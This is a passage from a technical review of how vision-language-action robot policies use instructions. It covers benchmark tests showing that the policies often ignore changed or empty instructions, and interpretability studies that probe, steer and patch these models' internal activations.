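An empty instruction is also an unusual input, and may make a policy fail even if it doesn't otherwise depend on words. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which every instruction was generic, such as "do something". A modified π0 succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on the Object subset, but in only 5.4% on Goal. The modification may explain part of the difference from Fang's 26.8%, but a tester should try several uninformative instructions before concluding that a policy depends on words.

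Giving π0.5 a different instruction cut its success on the old task from 98.2% to 66.8%, but the robot completed the new task in only 5.8% of attempts. The gripper touched the requested object in 11.4% of attempts, so most failures were not caused by difficulty handling it.

The answer changes with the scene. On the Goal subset, removing the words takes π0.5 from 98.0% to 10.2% and OpenVLA-OFT from 97.9% to 10.0%, close to the score of Lian's pictures-only model. (Fei and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT lost much of its success without words only on the Long subset, which is hard to reconcile with Fang's result.)

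Fang and colleagues also checked whether the robots could do the new tasks. In scenes from the Spatial subset, they removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up and repeated the new instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could evidently do many of these tasks, but often tried to pick up the familiar object when it was present.

### Where the arm goes instead

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested six released models in November 2026, including the newer SmolVLA and TurboVLA. The table gives success rates, and the LIBERO-PRO figures are averages over the Object, Goal and Spatial subsets.

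| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO: objects moved | LIBERO-PRO: different task | LIBERO-Plus: layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 60.0% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 73.2% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 11.2% | 27.3% | 74.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.5% | 24.7% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% | 85.8% |

π0.5 is still the best of these models, but it fails about two thirds of the time when objects move far enough or the task changes. Its much higher layout score shows how strongly a result depends on the chosen changes. The same caution applies to newer records on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for a world-action model, 2.1 points above π0.5. But the benchmark's language changes only reword the original task, so a policy could earn a high score without being able to switch to another.

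Zhang and colleagues also recorded where the gripper first closed. Suppose a model learned to fetch soup in one scene and butter in another. The tester sets up the soup scene, with the butter somewhere new, and asks for butter. The gripper can go to where it learned to fetch soup, to where the butter had been in the other scene, or to the butter itself. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the soup's place, so the instruction barely affected them. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the butter had been in the other scene, so they did respond to the word "butter", but as a cue for a remembered location.

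Moving an object without changing the instruction can't show whether a robot is going to the scene's usual destination or to the object's old place, because the two are then the same. A robot can also seem to follow the moved object by coincidence. π0.5 seemed to reach the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, but in some of them the object had been moved to another task's usual destination. Excluding those attempts reduced the count to 29.

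This test can't show why the arm went to the old place. The network may have failed to find the butter in the picture, or it may have found the butter and still produced the old movement. Zhang and colleagues had to look inside the network to tell these two cases apart.

### Adding instructions that nobody gave

If policies neglect words because each scene in their data comes with one task, training on more tasks per scene should help. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CAST* without making new recordings. They showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a moment from an existing recording and had it propose something else the robot could have done there. If a robot had put corn in a pot and there was also a plate, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". A separate policy trained on simple commands then generated a short matching movement. The researchers added the new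 instructions and movements to the original data, trained a VLA on the combined set, and compared it with one of the same design trained without the additions.

On a real robot arm, the two models did about equally well when only the relevant objects were present. The model with the added instructions succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, and the standard model in 32. With distracting objects on the table, the standard model succeeded in 19. The model with the added instructions succeeded in 32 if its scores on the six tasks are added up, although the paper prints a total of 35. Based on the task scores, the added instructions gained 13 successes, or 22 percentage points. Eight of the 13 came from one task, putting a mushroom in a pot. On another, putting it on a plate, successes fell from 8 to 4 with the added instructions.

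The evidence from a wheeled robot is stronger. It had to follow 27 instructions such as "move along the white wall", five times each. According to the individual scores, it succeeded in 68 of 135 attempts with the added instructions and 23 of 135 without them. That is a gain of 33 percentage points, although the paper reports 27. The robot improved even though human judges rated only about 70% of a sample of the new instruction labels as correct.

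Because the compared models had the same design, these results show that changing the data can reduce the weakness. Variety may not be the only reason, because the augmented models also had far more training examples. For the arm, Glossop and colleagues added 500,000 instructions and movements to 60,000 recordings. A control model trained with equally many rewordings of the original instructions would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The backbone also matters, since a wheeled robot trained on the augmented data without a vision-language backbone succeeded in only 44 of 135 attempts.

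Fang and colleagues found that a few real demonstrations can also help. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and tested it on four alternative tasks. The model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two of each.

More varied training data also helped models handle changes to the scene, but mainly the kinds of change that the data included. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on 20,000 further recordings that included new camera positions but no new start poses. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from new start poses.

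### Benchmark models and robots in use

Nearly all these results come from models fine-tuned on LIBERO's small set of scenes. That training may create much of the brittleness the tests find, especially in the subsets with one task per scene. Fang's experiments on a real robot don't settle this, because the researchers deliberately fine-tuned π0.5 on unbalanced data. Even so, the model picked up a cube in 50% of attempts and a basketball in 60%, though neither object was in the fine-tuning data. π0.7's success with the reversed bins also suggests that broader training helps, although its developers ran that test themselves.

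Testing one change at a time overstates how well a robot will perform in a home, where it will often meet several changes at once. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 71.8% of attempts when Fei and colleagues changed only the layout and in 57.3% when they changed only the camera. With both changed, it succeeded in 36%, compared with the 41% or so expected if each change reduced success independently.

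## Reading and steering a policy's internal activity

Tests of behaviour can't show why an arm told to fetch butter reaches for where the butter used to be. Someone with the model's weights can look for the answer in its activations, by trying to predict something from them, breaking them into simpler parts, or changing them and watching what the arm does.

### The techniques on a small example

In π0.5's backbone, every element of the sequence has 2,048 activations at each layer. The examples here use two.

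A probe predicts something from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain information about how high the arm will lift a bowl. They record the activations x and the height y in many runs, and fit

ŷ = w · x + b

by choosing the w and b that minimise the average of (ŷ − y)². The policy itself doesn't change. If the result is w = (3, 4) and b = 1, activations of (1, 2) give a prediction of 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 = 12 centimetres. The researcher then tests the probe on runs that they left out of the fitting.

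A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It scores a large set of features, keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and tries to rebuild the activations h from what remains:

z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let k be 1 and both constants 0. Each feature's score is then the dot product of its direction with h. For h = (2, 4) the scores are 2, 4 and 4.4. Because k is 1, only the third feature, which has the highest score, is kept, so ĥ = 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), with a squared error of 0.64. Researchers find out what the third feature stands for by looking at the moments in the recordings when it is most active.

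Steering changes the activations while the robot runs. The simplest method adds a direction v with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, adding αv changes (2, 4) to (5, 8). Clamping fixes the activity of a chosen neuron. If a neuron with activity a contributes a × w to its layer's output, setting its activity to α changes that output by (α − a)w. For a = 0.3, α = 10 and w = (0.6, 0.8), the change is (5.82, 7.76). The change from clamping varies with a, because the neuron ends at the same activity whatever the robot sees, whereas adding αv makes the same change every time.

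### Neurons that go with words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used clamping on neurons that they could name in advance. They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The activities a change with the input, but each w, called a value vector, is fixed. Value vectors have the same format as the network's final output, which the model converts into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers applied that conversion to each value vector and listed the highest-scoring words. One neuron's list included "fast" and "quickly", and some lists consisted almost entirely of spellings of "up".

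They also sampled ten random neurons per layer from a π0 model and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on. Neurons whose top words shared a theme were about as common after robot training as before. The word lists show that the vocabulary remained after training, but they don't show that a "fast" neuron makes an arm move faster.

To test that, the researchers clamped groups of 10 or 20 of OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 neurons while it did ten long tasks in LIBERO. The gripper moved 28% further on average with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones, and 149% further in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes (the difference divided by the spread) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison showed almost no effect. The 28% figure compares "fast" with "slow" rather than with the unmodified model,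 so it doesn't show which group changed the movement.

Clamping "up" neurons in all layers produced an average displacement of 0.098 along the Y axis, compared with 0.086 when only the later half of the layers was used and 0.007 with only the earlier half. Vertical movement in LIBERO is usually along z, so the arm may not have gone up.

The physical tests used a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. The researchers fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level, always with the instruction "place penguin in basket". They then ran each test condition ten times. The arm's paths were lowest when six neurons associated with "low" had their activations clamped at 10. Clamping six random neurons made little difference, and adding "low" to the prompt had less effect than clamping the "low" neurons.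 The word "low" didn't appear in any of the recordings' instructions, so the model must have linked it to low movements in some other way. This is the paper's best evidence that word meanings influence movement.

The "high" neurons had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model's normal path may already count as high. In a second task, with a toy seal, "slow" neurons reduced the predicted speed and "fast" ones had little effect. The researchers computed these steered movements alongside the normal ones, but the robot executed only the normal ones. The test therefore shows how steering changed the network's output at each moment, but not how a slowed robot would have completed the task.

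### A probe that also steers

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from behaviour instead of words. They fit a probe for the outcome they care about, then make the smallest change to the activations that brings the probe's prediction within a chosen range:

u = (limit − ŷ) × w ÷ ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries. In the bowl example, the prediction was 12 centimetres. With a limit of 10, u = −2 × (3, 4) ÷ 25 = (−0.24, −0.32). The activations become (0.76, 1.68), and the probe predicts 10. If the prediction is already within the range, the activations stay the same. The formula guarantees that the probe's prediction will be within the range, but the arm may still lift the bowl above 10 centimetres.

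The researchers tested this on π0.5, with 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 runs on a real arm for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred.

| Preferred outcome | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Häon's method | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle gripped at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug gripped by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
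| Banana chosen for a blender, not a fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl chosen for an oven, not plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are large, and the steering added only about 1% to the computing time. The results also include a useful check by another team on Häon's method, which made performance worse on the wine bottle. In a further test, the method kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of runs but never raised it above 20 centimetres. Häon and colleagues found the same one-sided effect with their penguin. Limiting the commanded movements also worked well for lift height, so a developer who only wants a height limit has little reason to alter activations.

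Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes to runs of the unmodified policy. For the mug, 14% of 50 runs is seven handle grasps. The steering increased how often the robot used a grasp it could already perform, which is useful but doesn't explain why the robot normally grasps the rim.

### Information the policy may not use

The same team fitted probes to predict the gripper's position from the internal activity of four VLAs. The probes' R² scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Probes for the robot's next movement did clearly worse, and they scored about a third lower on real recordings than on simulated ones.

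Most of these models receive measurements of the arm's position as input, so a probe that scores highly on position may only be recovering a number that the network was given a few layers earlier. OpenVLA gets only a picture and an instruction, so any position decoded from it must come from the picture, but the probe still can't show that later layers use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could easily decode the instruction from activations even where changing it had little effect on behaviour, so later layers may not use the instruction in those cases.

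Molinari and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether OpenVLA contains a model of how the world changes. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), Molinari's team tested whether a probe could use the network's intermediate activations to recover the transition from one state to the next. A probe could succeed because the network predicts consequences, or because the network stores the present scene and the next movement, which the probe combines into a prediction that the policy never makes. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the probe with one that gets only the scene and the movement, and then remove the transition information from the network to see whether the robot acts differently.

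A probe can still be useful even if it doesn't explain the robot's behaviour. Yang and Mokalla report in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the confidence of a probe for movement direction was their strongest signal that π0.5 would fail a LIBERO task. A developer could use that signal to stop a robot without knowing what was going wrong.

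### Features chosen for their clarity

A probe can only detect properties that researchers choose in advance. Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA to find features without choosing their meanings first. They judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features (79%) interpretable. Choosing at random guards against cherry-picking, but their standard was generous because they also counted features that respond to a single memorized scene.

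The researchers then sorted the features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised ones. They labelled 30 features by hand, choosing only clear examples, and fitted a classifier to four statistics, such as how many episodes a feature appears in. In one backbone layer of a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, it classified 32 of 2,044 active features as general. Across four layers, the share was 2.6%. For a π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of real recordings with 1,545 different tasks, the share was 10.8%.

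Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied data lead to more general features. That is plausible, but they fitted a separate classifier for each dataset. Their published formula for LIBERO gives a 28% chance of being general to a feature that appears in half the episodes, once in each, for a fifth of the episode and with a peak activity of 1. Their formula for DROID gives the same feature a 57% chance. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the classifiers. Their comparison of checkpoints avoids this problem by using one classifier, but the typical score fell only from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000.

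They steered the policy with two of the clearest general features, testing each on three tasks. One was normally active when the gripper hovered above an object before grasping it. When they added its direction throughout the run, the arm went to the object and stayed above it without picking it up. The other was active while the robot carried something to its destination. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where in one run it pushed a basket aside.

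Both results match what the researchers expected from the recordings, which is better evidence than a label alone. But the researchers chose these two features from thousands because they were easy to understand, so the results can't show how well the others would respond to steering. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay old behaviour. Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature isn't guaranteed to stand for a single human concept.

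### What removing a feature shows

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features by a rule instead of by hand. A program finds turning points in the gripper's path and groups them into recurring events, such as grasps and releases. It then scores every active feature by how sharply its activity changes at those events. The researchers set the highest-scoring features to zero one at a time and measured how often the robot still succeeded. They compared the results with those from zeroing random features and features that are highly active throughout a task.

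| Where they removed a feature | No removal | Event features | Highly active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events mattered more than features that were merely active. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature mattered much, but the policy may still use them. If two features both carry the cup's position, the policy can rely on either one when the other is removed, and only removing both would show that it needs the information. Jin and colleagues also point out that the backbone affects movement only indirectly, through the action expert.

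In the action expert, by contrast, removing almost any high-scoring feature stopped the robot from succeeding, so the failure is little evidence of what that feature does. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing a feature also harmed performance on other tasks nearly as much as on the task the feature was selected for.

Amplifying features gave a more specific effect. The researchers measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl in two tasks, trying three selected and three random features in each. Amplifying one selected feature to 1.5 times its normal activity made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher than usual in one task, and amplifying one random feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres in the other. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. These were the most striking cases from a small search. Because a random feature can also change the lift, the selected feature's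 effect is weak evidence that the network uses it to represent height. The same caution applies to every study of this kind.

The autoencoder itself may also miss what matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in OpenVLA's layer 16 with the autoencoder's version, which accounted for 99.9% of their variance, the robot never succeeded. OpenVLA picks each movement from 256 steps, so a small error can select the wrong step and the errors add up. A list of features can thus describe nearly everything in the activations and still leave out something that the robot needs. (π0.5 passed the same test almost unharmed.)

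### Steering towards successful runs

Some researchers steer without naming any feature. Miao and colleagues (2026) push the activations of one layer towards a subspace, or set of directions, that is typical of successful runs. According to Grant and colleagues, this raised success in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* finds such a subspace from a few successful and failed runs with a conceptor, an operator that keeps some directions and shrinks others. In the standard definition, the share it keeps of each direction is

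variance ÷ (variance + c)

With c = 1, a direction keeps 90% of its size if the successful runs have a variance of 9 along it, and 20% if they have a variance of 0.25.

A higher success rate is useful in practice, and may be what matters most to a developer, but it explains little about the policy. It shows that successful and failed runs differ in those directions and that the difference affects the outcome, but the subspace could represent the position of the object, a steadier grip, or whatever makes a scene resemble the training data.

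### The object or its usual place

Because objects in LIBERO hardly change places, a feature that is active whenever the robot goes for the butter could represent the butter or its location. Grant and colleagues argue that this ambiguity affects every feature learned from such data. Steering can't resolve it, because steering towards "butter" and steering towards "back left" send the arm to the same point. Swann's destination feature has the same problem, so it needs to be tested with the basket moved.

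The same doubt applies to experiments in which a robot chooses between real objects. If the banana lay on the same side in most of Buurmeijer's runs, a probe for "banana" could have learned the side, and steering would still have scored 100%. Grant and colleagues also report that Swann's team steered which object a real π0.5 robot chose when the prompt was empty. Even weak steering might decide the choice when there is no competing instruction, so the test is weaker evidence about whether the feature would outweigh a clear request for the other object.

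Jin and colleagues controlled for position in their test on a real robot. They asked a fine-tuned π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips, and balanced the layouts so that neither colour was associated with one side. Suppressing a feature in the action expert's last layer moved the gripper further from the requested chips, but did not reliably control which colour it approached. Buurmeijer's team steered the backbone instead, so the weaker control may be due to where Jin and colleagues intervened rather than to the balanced layouts. Repeating the banana test with the objects' places swapped in half the runs would help to show which explanation is right.

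## Swapping internal activity between tasks

Researchers can test whether a network's activations represent an object or its usual location by recording them in one run, copying them into another run where the objects are in different places, and observing where the robot's arm moves. What they can learn depends on where in the network they copy the activations.

### Activation patching and a cheaper estimate

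Activation patching starts from two inputs that differ in one respect, such as an instruction and an altered version of it. The researcher saves the activations from a run on each, then repeats the altered run with one layer's activations taken from the original run:

effect of a layer = M(altered run with that layer's original activations) − M(altered run)

M is a number that summarises the output, such as the error compared with a demonstration of the original task. If the error is 0.9 in the altered run and 0.3 after the swap, the effect is −0.6, so restoring this one layer removes two thirds of the error.

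*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) traces the method to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020 and points out its cost. Every layer needs its own run for every input, so 18 layers and 10,000 inputs take 180,000 extra runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (original activations − altered activations) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M lists how fast M changes with a small change in each activation. One backward pass computes it for all layers at once. The estimate assumes that M changes at the same rate all the way from one set of activations to the other.

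This assumption fails when part of a network works like a switch. An attention weight sets how much one element of the sequence draws on another. In a simple case, it equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s) for a score s. If the swap moves s from −6 to 6, the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.998. The slope at −6 is 0.0025, so the estimated rise is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, while the actual rise is 0.995. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites such saturated attention as a known case that the estimate misses.

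*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates only weakly matched the exact effects in a language model (R² = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a second-order term, though in the example above that would raise the estimate only to 0.21. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in the language model GPT-2, which suggests measuring those four exactly.

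### Task A's activity in task B

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole runs. They recorded a policy's activations at every time step while it did task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction of task B, and at each step replaced the activations of chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A. They reasoned that if the recorded activations contained a concept such as "pick up the cup", the robot should carry it out in a way that fits the new scene, but if they contained a path, the arm should repeat the path from task A.

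The researchers tested five VLAs in a total of over 420,000 runs. They scored each insertion by comparing the robot's movement with its normal movements in the two tasks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for movements in the same direction and 0 for movements at right angles.

Δ = cos(movement, A's movement) − cos(movement, B's movement)

override rate = cases with Δ above 0.05 ÷ cases with Δ above 0.05 or below −0.05

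Suppose the movement is (1, 0) in task A and (0, 1) in task B, and the robot moves (0.8, 0.6) after the insertion. The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.2 and the case counts for A. A movement of (0.6, 0.8) would count for B, and a movement equally similar to both would be a tie, which the override rate leaves out. With 30 cases for A, 10 for B and 60 ties, the override rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%, although only 30% of all cases clearly resemble A.

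| Model | Override rate | Rate with ties included | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the second rate is based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded movement. Ties made up only 5.6% of GR00T's cases, so including them can't account for most of the fall from 57.0% to 6.7%. The second rate also covers fewer runs, 180 instead of 270, but the change of measure is the more likely reason for the fall. Judged by gripper velocity, the insertion stopped GR00T from doing task B but rarely made it do task A.

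When the researchers inserted activations into SmolVLA's action expert, the override rate was 78.6% and the arm tended to reach for the wrong places. When they inserted them into the vision-language part, the rate was 25.6% and the arm tended to stall. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower overall rate to the way its two parts alternate, but their intervention also differed. They replaced a layer's whole output in the other models, but in SmolVLA they could replace only what the feed-forward part of the layer adds, so some of task B's activity got through. The table doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the intervention.

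### The same experiment on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial arm. Two of the tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the robot did the inserted task instead of the requested one.

| Condition | Stacking inserted, toy requested | Toy inserted, stacking requested |
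|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No insertion | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures of the toy task, the arm first reached for the toy but couldn't grasp it.

The researchers next moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed without grasping anything. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace.

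### Why the arm had to go to the old place

This conclusion is doubtful because of where the researchers inserted the recorded activations. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert (layers 16 and 17). After the last layer, the network only converts the activations into a velocity, so when those activations come from the recording, the current camera images can't affect the velocity.

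The arithmetic of flow matching shows how close this comes to replaying recorded commands. Suppose that in the recorded run the action expert started from noise of −0.4 and ended at a movement of 0.8, so its velocity was 1.2. If the new run starts from noise of 0.5 and the inserted activations again give a velocity of 1.2, the result is

0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7

The movement is wrong by the difference between the two noise values, 0.9. Grant and colleagues ran into this problem on the physical arm, and solved it by reusing the recorded noise. In simulation, they confirmed that inserting layers 16 and 17 with the recorded noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. (Their other simulated insertions used fresh noise, but the override rate compares only the directions of movement, and it stayed high.)

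An arm that replays a recorded movement will go to the old place even if its policy normally tracks objects perfectly. This policy did respond to the object's position, since the arm reached for the moved object when the researchers requested the recorded task without inserting any activity. The 50 trials therefore show that the last layers specify a movement, as the last layers of any policy must, but not that the policy remembers places.

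The researchers ran several controls on simulated π0.5, which answer other objections:

- Random activations of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 runs, about the level of chance. A strong disturbance alone therefore doesn't produce task A's movements.
- Mixing the recorded and current activations in equal parts made 34 of 35 runs resemble task A, and a quarter share did so in 4 of 35. The effect doesn't depend on replacing the activations completely.
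- Models fine-tuned on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations all gave 54 of 54, so a shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the result.
- Inserting the recorded steps in shuffled order still gave 87%, against 100% in the right order. A run can therefore count as an override without repeating task A's movements in sequence.

All of these controls used the same two layers, so they can't show what would happen at a point where the scene can still redirect the arm. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the movements might be tied to positions relative to the scene, which they could have tested by shifting the whole simulated world.

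Tests without any insertion, such as those where π0.5 reached for the butter's old location, give better evidence that policies rely on remembered places. Grant and colleagues also report that changing the object's name in a fixed scene made no statistically significant difference to where π0.5's gripper ended up. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a fine-tuned policy that had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers swapped the fruit with another object, the robot grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 attempts and otherwise reached for its original location. The arm in Grant's test did follow the object, but the object's old place was empty and the policy had different training. Fine-tuned policies may well differ in whether they follow a moved object, and the same policy may follow an object to an empty spot yet fail when something else stands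 in the object's old place.

### Testing for object or place earlier in the network

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a better test. The researchers copied activations inside the backbone, where later layers can still combine them with the current scene, and used the same noise in both runs. They studied π0.5 and two open VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

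Suppose one scene has a banana on the left and an apple on the right, with the instruction "pick up the banana". A second scene has the fruits swapped and the instruction "pick up the apple". Normally, the arm goes left in both. If activations copied from the first run into the second encode the object, the arm should now go right, to the banana. If they encode the place, it should still go left. Another comparison swaps the fruits but keeps the instruction the same, so the arm normally goes left in the first scene and right in the second. Here, copying the activations should redirect the arm to the left only if they encode the place.

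The backbone contained both kinds of information, in different parts. In the early to middle layers, the activations for the noun ("banana") determined which object the arm chose. In the middle to late layers, activations at other text positions carried the object's location, and copying them redirected the movement.

The researchers also measured where the action expert takes in this information. They scored each copy by how far it moved the arm's planned path from the original path towards the intended one, as a percentage of the distance between the two. In MolmoBot, replacing what the action expert receives from layer 24 alone moved the path over half the way, and replacing three neighbouring layers moved it close to 70%. π0.5 reached over 70% with three layers, and MolmoAct2 just over 40%. They measured only the first time step of each run, when both objects are in view.

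A map like this is more convincing if it predicts the effect of a change to the network. The researchers removed most of the connections between MolmoBot's backbone and its action expert.

| Connections kept in MolmoBot | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | From the start | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Adapted from the released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Adapted from the released model | 17.8% |

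The version with layer 12 serves as the control, because it had the same further training as the version with layer 24 but layer 12 lies outside the band that patching had identified. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts when its action expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 with all its connections. Grant's insertion at layers 16 and 17 was therefore at or after the end of the band where π0.5's action expert gets most of the information it needs about the target.

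### Instructions that the network encodes but may not use

Grant and colleagues also changed the instructions without inserting any internal activity. When they told π0.5 "do not" followed by the task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to stop a robot by talking to it. But it is weak evidence that the policy ignores language, because a policy that responds to "pick up" and "bowl" but has never learned what "not" means would do the same.

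The researchers argue that policies use language only when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour fits this claim, as it did in Fang's tests with an empty instruction. SmolVLA's fits less well, because without an instruction it failed all 500 attempts on LIBERO's Object subset, where the scene does determine the task.

Even where behaviour barely changed, a probe on late-layer activations identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy for every VLA. The categories included correct, empty and negated instructions. These differ in length and form, so the probe could score highly even if the network didn't represent what the instruction means.

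In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that accurately read the requested object from the network's internal activity. When they asked for a different object in the same LIBERO scene, π0.5 went for the new object in 13.0% of attempts and the old one in 86.5%. GR00T N1.7 went for the new object in 1.3% and the old one in 96.5%. The new object's name was available inside the network but rarely determined the choice. They also found that the instruction contributed little to the action expert's attention compared with the images.

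### Five ways to corrupt an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find where language affects the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's Long subset and changed the instruction in five ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "tankard" |
| Broader term | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
| Opposite direction | "left" becomes "right" |
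| Object not in the scene | "mug" becomes "harmonica" |
| Empty instruction | No words |

M was the error relative to the original demonstration, so it would be large both for a policy that correctly followed the new direction and for one whose behaviour the change only disrupted.

Changed directions and empty instructions had strong effects, while synonyms and absent objects had weak ones. A weak effect is desirable for synonyms but a bad sign for absent objects, because a robot told to move a harmonica that isn't there should not behave almost as if it had been told to move a mug. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

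π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T to changes in nouns. In π0.5 the effects were strongest in the first layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. In GR00T they were concentrated in the first ten or so of 32 layers and rose and fell in step with the layers that read from the backbone.

These results come mostly from attribution patching, which Wulff and Cangelosi checked against exact patching on some layers. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946, but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. In four of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of changing a direction was between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effect was between about −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates were far too small and had the wrong sign. Exact patching confirms that directions matter in π0.5, but the detailed map of its layers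 needs to be redone with that method.

The signs of the effects are confusing in another way. Under the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original activations reduced the error, as one would expect in a layer that processes the instruction. But Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that negative values in the late layers may be cases where the corrupted instruction helped, which would give a positive value under the formula. The sizes of the effects are easier to interpret.

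They also checked whether inputs with similar activations before each change still had similar activations afterwards. In GR00T, changing a direction barely altered these similarities but strongly affected the output. A developer who examined only these similarities could therefore miss a change that affects the robot's movement.

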